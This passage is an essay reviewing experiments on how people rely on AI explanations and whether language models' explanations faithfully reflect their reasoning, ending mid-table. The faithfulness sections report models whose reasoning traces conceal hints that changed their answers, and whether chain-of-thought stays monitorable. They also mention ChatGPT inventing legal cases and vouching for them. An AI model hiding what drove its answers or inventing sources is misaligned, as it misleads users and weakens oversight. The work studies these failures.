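A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, rather than making the answer easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with estimates of the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the right ingredient and suggested replacing another. Two of the interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing interfaces made people request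 them with a click, wait 30 seconds for them, or decide first and then revise.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing interfaces. Many people who rejected the AI's choice picked another wrong ingredient, so the right one was found only 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with the forcing interfaces. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals.

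Across all meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with both kinds of interface (56% and 57%). These averages imply that forcing also made people accept slightly fewer right suggestions, roughly 67% instead of 72%. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions would then have grown from about 8 points to 19. The wider gap had little effect on accuracy because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether the explanations did any harm, because no group saw the suggestions without them.

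The abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People found the forcing interfaces more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them less and were less keen to use them, but these differences were small and not statistically significant. Trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, but that may only mean that people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

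Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the suggestion was wrong, it raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

### Asking the explanations questions

People might also engage more with explanations if they could ask for the ones they wanted. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their answer.

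The control group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which facts mattered most or what minimal change to the application would reverse the prediction. One group used a dashboard and another used a chatbot with fixed menus. A third group used a chatbot that also directed them back to the facts behind their own first decision. The fourth group could type any question to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and put the results into prose.

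The paper reports how often people were right and how often they agreed with the AI. Since each application had only two possible verdicts, these averages also show roughly how often people accepted right and wrong predictions:

| What people saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% |
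| Chatbot with menus | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Chatbot with menus and steering | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | 63% |

All four interfaces increased acceptance of wrong predictions more than acceptance of right ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the predictions. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot, the most fluent interface, rejected only about 7% of the wrong predictions, compared with 30% in the control group.

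Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the control group. Everyone had also made their own decision before seeing the prediction, as in one of the forcing interfaces that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Fok and Weld's argument explains it better. People could spend an hour learning why the model classified an applicant as creditworthy and still have no way to verify the prediction.

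He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, and some of their results suggest one. People who used the dashboard or either menu chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did. According to the abstract, the conversational interface also led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the paper's test found no significant difference. The researchers also compared the three facts that people said had most influenced their decisions with the facts that had most influenced the model's predictions. The GPT-4 group's facts matched the model's significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. This is an indirect measure of understanding, though, because people may know what a model relies on and still prefer their own reasons.

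### Small payments and simple models

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars for a short session. Some of their overreliance may come from having little at stake, since larger bonuses reduced it in the maze experiments. They also had little time to learn where a model tends to fail. One participant in Bansal and colleagues' study, who was shown the right answer after every book review, stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two mistakes. Months of working with the same system might make people better at judging when to trust it, or might make them complacent. Pooling the results of these experiments can't correct for the limitations they share.

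The AI systems were limited too. Several were simulations or simple regressions, and even the language model that Bansal and colleagues used could not write its own arguments for the LSAT questions. The explanations were mostly highlighted words, lists of facts, or numbers. For some tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, no explanation could establish the answer in advance. A more capable system can argue for its answer in prose, which might give people steps they can check or might just be more persuasive.

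## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer. The highlights and charts in the older experiments mostly pointed to information people already had, whereas a paragraph adds facts and steps of reasoning. People who can check these may catch a wrong answer, much as they caught the broken routes in the maze experiments. Those who can't solve the problem or look anything up have to judge the paragraph by how it reads, and one defending a wrong answer can read just as well as one defending a right answer.

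Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default. People submitted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 in the wrong answers they submitted and 5.97 in the right ones. They then retried the same questions with suggested follow-ups such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. Everyone saw explanations, so this study can't show whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers without them.

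### Explanations or search results

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared asking a chatbot with reading search results as ways to check a claim. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard to judge because crowd workers had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool other people.

The participants were divided into five groups of 16. Some saw only the claims, and others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program for each claim. ChatGPT read the same paragraphs and wrote a verdict on each claim with a short explanation. Its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. It also wrote arguments for both possible verdicts.

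| What people saw besides the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

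Discrimination here means people's agreement with ChatGPT's verdict when it was right minus their agreement when it was wrong. The same definition applies to people who never saw the verdict.

Overall, the explanations seem to have worked as well as the paragraphs. People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations, 73% with paragraphs and 59% with neither, and they took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with paragraphs. But people who read the explanations caught only 35% of ChatGPT's mistakes, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

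No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so some or all of this overreliance may come from the verdict itself.

Whether explanations or paragraphs give better overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people's behaviour stayed the same, explanations would beat paragraphs whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT in mid-2023 was right on 78% of these claims, and current models are far more accurate. But people with explanations scored below 78%, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict without reading the explanation. For anyone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the 35% matters more than overall accuracy.

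People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim stated, correctly, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and lies in a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim". Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, compared with 69.7% of those with self-contradictory ones. The self-contradictory explanations came from only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. Readers lose this clue if models learn to defend wrong answers without contradicting themselves.

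In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, each of the 308 participants saw eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
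| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Kim and colleagues emphasise that explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Acceptance rose more for right answers, though the paper does not report this difference as significant. Links alone significantly improved discrimination, by about 16 points (p = 0.002).

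The study's design may exaggerate how persuasive explanations are. Every participant saw some answers with explanations and some without, and 28 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no explanation. People who saw only answers without explanations might have been less suspicious of them.

The links helped even though 189 participants never opened one. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict the wrong answers. Links to unreliable or invented sources might just make an answer look credible.

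These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that people need a way to verify the answer. In both experiments, people given evidence to check the answer against caught fewer mistakes when they also got an explanation (43% instead of 54% in the fact-checking experiment, and 23.1% instead of 31.8% in the experiment with links). The fact-checkers didn't save time either, taking 2.7 minutes per claim.

### Longer explanations and more confident wording

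If people can't check an explanation, they may judge it by its length or tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

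The researchers measured discrimination by pairing right answers with wrong ones and checking how often a participant gave the right one the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59% or 60%. The same measure gave between 75% and 78% for the models' confidence, the probability they internally assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see. The models' internal states therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

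On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. However, the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM2 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them even without reading the explanations. The comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't have this problem.

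In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

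This is good evidence that length makes an answer more convincing. It is weaker evidence that ordinary explanations are uninformative, because the researchers had told the models how much certainty to express, regardless of the probability the models gave their answers. A model might write that it was "not completely sure" of an answer it gave a high probability, and then make a good argument for it. Such mixed signals could explain why people did worse here than in the first experiment.

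Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only those responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests a simple way to make answers more legible, since people only have to read "I am not sure" rather than check the reasoning. However, the researchers didn't test matched explanations on new participants, and the method depends on the model's confidence being a fairly good guide to when it is wrong.

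Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied tone together with flaws in reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a short description of it, and an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A language model had written sound reasoning for each verdict, and the researchers then introduced flaws into most of it by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the wording, making it hedged, neutral or confident.

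People said that the reasoning contained an error in 69.0% of cases when it contradicted itself, 66.3% when it included an invented detail, 39.4% when a step was missing and 15.5% when it was sound. Missing steps may be hard to notice because there is no text to point to, although some participants may have thought the step too obvious to spell out. The question required only a yes or no, so people could answer correctly without finding the flaw. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stricter standard that also requires people to locate the faulty step.

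People were less likely to report an error when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%), but confident wording barely changed how much they said they trusted the system. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these percentages appear to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, since people reported errors in 58% of the flawed reasoning on average. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

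People also reported errors more often when the verdict was wrong, judged by the scenarios' labels, which showed what earlier annotators had considered acceptable. When the verdict matched the label, people reported an error in 4% of the sound reasoning and 55% of the self-contradictory reasoning. When it didn't, these figures were 27% and 82%. The difference between sound and contradictory reasoning was about the same in both cases (51 and 55 percentage points), so people seem to have become more willing to report an error when the verdict was wrong, but not much better at recognising one.

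These participants could also judge the situations for themselves. When the reasoning was sound by the researchers' criteria, they rated their agreement with right verdicts at 5.86 out of 7 and with wrong verdicts at 2.54. No group saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the reasoning swayed people. But fluent reasoning clearly didn't persuade most of them to accept a wrong moral verdict that they could assess themselves.

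### Five ways to present an exam answer

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers written by the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

Besides the answer-only and post-hoc explanation groups, the study had three more groups of 25. One saw R1's full reasoning trace. Another saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots usually show. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer, which a model had written afterwards.

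| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Post-hoc explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

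(The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and agree with the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 53.8% for the answer alone.)

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and about as well with the reasoning trace as with the arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments "genuinely" improved this ability. The summary also led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, though by less than the two-sided arguments, which the paper says were the only explanations to do both.

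The paper's introduction reports that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest when the answer appeared alone (47.3%) and lower with every kind of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%).

The statistical tests in the appendix don't settle the matter. Each compares the group that saw two-sided arguments with one other group. The two-sided group judged answers more accurately than the answer-only group (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). But its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of any other group with explanations, and the comparison with the reasoning trace found practically no difference (p = 0.933). Because half the answers were right, accuracy equals 50% plus half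 of discrimination, so the accuracy tests also test discrimination. They don't show that two-sided arguments improved it more than the other explanations did. The researchers didn't test whether the trace, the summary or the one-sided explanation improved accuracy over the answer alone.

Even the two significant results are uncertain, because neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made for each outcome. In a simpler calculation in the same appendix, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

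The groups were too small for firmer conclusions. Each made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If those judgments were independent, the difference in discrimination between any two groups has a margin of error of about 19 points. On average, the four groups that saw explanations did 12 points better than the group that saw only the answer, with a margin of error of about 15. Explanations may therefore have helped people considerably or not at all. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the researchers would have needed nearly 200 people in each group.

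Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they couldn't solve, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and between 56.7% and 58.9% with the other three kinds. On problems they said they could solve immediately, they did best with the answer alone (80.0%) and worst with the two-sided arguments (61.5%). These subgroups are smaller still, but if the pattern is real, prose explanations help most when people can't work out the answer themselves, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for highlighted words.

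The researchers acknowledge that some participants may also have looked for help elsewhere. This is a practical problem for online experiments. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes one that excluded 36 people because they repeatedly copied text from the maths questions or the AI's answers.

### Arguments for both sides

Two-sided arguments had a similar effect in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, 56% of people who saw arguments for both sides were right, compared with 35% of those who saw a one-sided explanation. But when ChatGPT's verdict was right, the two-sided arguments lowered the share of people who were right from 87% to 73%. Both differences were significant. Since ChatGPT was usually right, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided arguments and 74%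 with the one-sided explanation. The two-sided group also had no verdict to follow, which may account for part of the difference.

In both experiments, people who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones than people who saw a one-sided explanation. They were also slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 7 points in the fact-checking experiment and 5 points in the exam experiment. The two-sided arguments mainly made people more doubtful, which is useful if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

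Two-sided arguments help most when the case for the wrong side is visibly worse. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that Neptune has 14 moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13 moons". Sometimes ChatGPT did not argue for the wrong side and endorsed the same verdict twice. When people explained how they had decided, 26.9% of their comments mentioned that both sides agreed, and 41.8% mentioned which side was more convincing.

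A model can also invent a convincing case for the wrong side. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT wrote one paragraph supporting the claim, which repeated that he ranked third, and one opposing it, which gave his correct rank of fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader who saw only the two paragraphs could not tell which one reported it accurately.

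Arguments against a right answer can be empty as well. In an example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, but didn't show that R1 had made any of them. Someone who can integrate will dismiss this quickly, but others may take it as a reason to doubt the answer. Debates between models, in which each side can attack the other's case, are one attempt to solve this problem.

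### When an explanation seems to help

Explanations also affect whether people have further questions for an AI. Kim and colleagues asked participants after each answer whether they wanted to ask the AI anything else. When the answer had no links, adding an explanation lowered the share who did from 71.4% to 28.2% if the answer was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% if it was wrong. Participants were about equally satisfied whether the answer was right or wrong, and the explanation made them less interested in asking another question even when one might have exposed a mistake.

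Palod and colleagues' participants found the post-hoc explanation helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer more often than they found the actual reasoning trace helpful. The published percentages imply that they found the explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, and the trace helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones.

Participants' ratings of how helpful a trace was were closely related to whether they accepted the answer. They rejected only 8 of 51 wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 38 of 49 when they didn't. A trace that people couldn't follow may have worked as a warning, although it also led them to reject 18 of 38 right answers. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

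## Whether explanations match the model's reasoning, and whether readers notice

People can find a reasoning trace helpful without knowing whether it reports what produced the answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing the model's input. If a change alters the answer but the trace or explanation doesn't mention the change, it has left out a cause.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential version of this test in 2023. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They repeat the question with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. A trace that argues for the new option on scientific grounds alone may be convincing, but it omits the professor's opinion, which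 changed the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on two models trained to write long traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and describes a larger test of 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 academic questions, and five hints added to the text changed 10,276 of about 30,000 answers.

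Young measured acknowledgment of the hint in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search counted any mention of it, and three other models judged the traces where the search found none.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
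| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A trace can contain a mention of the opinion followed by independent arguments for the same option, so the opinion may have mattered more than the trace suggests. But the mention would still alert a reader, so the higher figure may be more relevant to people who check answers.

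Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. A sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers, some of which might have changed anyway. If 186 of the changes in the table's first row also happened by chance, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and excluding them would raise the share acknowledged from 35.5% to about 50%.

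With Claude as the judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young thinks the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Faithfulness rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

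Whether a model conceals its use of a hint also depends on what it has to do with the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested sometimes concealed their use of simple hints, but only one clearly did so when using the hint required a calculation. If a model has to write out the calculation, it can hardly keep it out of the trace.

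Even a trace that mentions the hint helps only people who read the trace. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment, but the data don't establish this, because the prompt asked for exactly one option and many final answers may have been too short to mention anything else.

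Hint tests also cover only causes that researchers plant. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that produced an improvement of 35 points on hints but only 2 points on more general questions. Models that have learned to report planted hints may therefore still leave out the causes of their everyday answers.

### Edits that should flip the answer

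Researchers can also ask the model what would change its answer. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and, when asked, gives 110 as a reading at which it would have predicted a low risk. To test this, researchers change the reading to 110 and ask for a prediction in a new conversation. If the model still predicts a high risk, its explanation was wrong about its own behaviour.

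In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reported such a test of ten models. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text as little as possible to reverse their own verdict. These are the shares of edits that worked, averaged over three ways of asking:

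| Model family | Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Film reviews | 4% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | Sentence pairs | 20% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Film reviews | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Sentence pairs | 51% | 94% |

The researchers estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points. With rates already near 90%, gains that large can't continue for long, and they had already stopped among the Qwen models, where the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 32-billion-parameter one. All ten models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

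A successful edit also doesn't require much self-knowledge. In one example, the original review called a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the edited version called it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Any competent writer could have made that change without knowing which criticisms had influenced the model. The smallest models may have failed because they couldn't write a suitable edit.

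Kalyvas and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that models gave less faithful explanations when they first had to list the words behind their verdict. Averaged over all the models and both tasks, 63% of these edits worked, compared with 62% without that instruction and 65% when the models made the edit in the same conversation as the verdict. Listing the words lowered the success rate of the three largest Qwen models. In most cases it also raised the share of changes that fell on words people had marked as important, so an instruction can make an explanation look more human without making it more faithful.

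Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to measure whether an edit was larger than necessary. In one of their tasks, a model predicted whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected the model's predictions for all 1,600 combinations in their dataset, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They could then calculate how far a successful edit overshot:

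excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest edit that changes the answer

When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for any edit that would change its prediction, it always succeeded, but it overshot by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, which is a true but nearly useless explanation. When they asked for the smallest sufficient edit, only about 40% of o3's edits changed its prediction.

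The other six models had the same problem. Across all the models and tasks, the models produced the right edit 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest one. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain this. The researchers reworded one prompt in 50 ways for a Llama model, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording.

Here the models overestimated how much small changes would matter, but models can also underestimate the effect of a change. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes models that answered questions using an image and text, then predicted their answers with one of the two missing. When the researchers removed the image or text, the answers in most cases changed more often than the models had predicted.

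### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation may be informative if it helps someone predict how the model will treat a similar case, even if it doesn't identify an exact threshold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models played the part of readers. They predicted what the first model would say about another patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers then calculated:

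normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

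This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information about the model. But depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, four men would die if a vehicle continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have expected it to continue again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

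The readers were language models, so these gains may not carry over to people. People might ignore a useful detail in an explanation, or notice an omission that the models missed.

Whether faithfulness rises with scale seems to depend on the model one starts from. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more informative as the Qwen 3 models got larger, but found no clear trend among proprietary models. The share of explanations that misled all five readers fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model to 7.4% for a much larger one, close to GPT-5.2's 7.7%. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints, with two 32-billion-parameter models scoring 56.3% and 81.0%.

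So very small models explain themselves badly, but making models larger than a moderate size hasn't clearly helped. None of these three studies included the most capable models of late 2026.

### Causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied what causes models to behave unexpectedly in ordinary conversations. They had one model read another's responses, pick out something odd, and test possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses.

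In one case, someone asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down, so with the inputs 10 and 2 the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, for example claiming the result would be between 2 and 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it.

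A reader would be unlikely to guess this from Gemma's description of the script, and tools that read the model's internal activity didn't help much with such cases either. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour, it did no better with any of three such tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that really changed the behaviour.

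Training on thousands of such experiments made models much better at predicting how an edit would affect their own behaviour. But they only roughly matched Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversations. A model trained on another model's behaviour also predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

These results are hard to reconcile with the advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but the experiments were quite different. Karvonen and colleagues compared two small models after training, whereas Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested explanations from models without special training. It remains unclear how much information models have about their own decisions that an outsider couldn't infer.

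When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, these helped weaker models predict the behaviour on new cases but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### When an omitted cause doesn't matter

An explanation can fail all these tests and still help people check the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it left out the internal lookup table that Anthropic's researchers had found. But anyone can confirm the answer, 95, by following the schoolbook method it described.

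*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that users often need help with the answer itself more than a faithful account of how the model produced it. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does, and a description of the model's inner workings would only get in the way. Sarkar therefore suggests that systems offer arguments for and against their answers, with a warning that these don't explain how the system reached the answer.

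Sarkar also argues that language models can't report how they produced an answer, because an explanation is just more generated text and the model has no access to a record of the process. The finding that models' own explanations are more informative than other models' suggests models may have some access, though not much.

An AI's argument helps a reader check its answer only if the reader can test the argument against something else. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was that the cases could be found in legal databases. Searching those databases would have shown that the cases did not exist.

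Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend that people evaluate explanations as arguments, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That seems too strong for checking a single answer, where a sound argument is enough, but it is right for anyone who wants to predict how the model will behave in other cases. For example, a reader could find the principle against active measures sensible and still need to know that the model's choice depended on who would die.

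The tests can also be wrong about what caused an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. Collecting many responses, as Karvonen and colleagues did, guards against random variation, but no test can detect a cause that researchers didn't think to vary. Good results on one task may not carry over to another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task.

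### Wrong reasons for right advice

None of these experiments tested whether people notice when an explanation is misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran an early test of this, using examples from law and criminal justice. According to *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), the test showed that explanations of conventional models can mislead even experts. Because the researchers designed the explanations to mislead, the result does not show how often ordinary explanations fool experts.

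Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what happens when people get correct advice justified by wrong reasons. In their experiment, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, twelve with a level of AI support that depended on their group, and six more alone. They then described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions.

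The AI's classification was always correct. One group got no support, another saw only the classification, and two saw both the classification and an explanation. For one of these last two groups, the explanation didn't fit the style the AI had identified.

| What people saw | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for their descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
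| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
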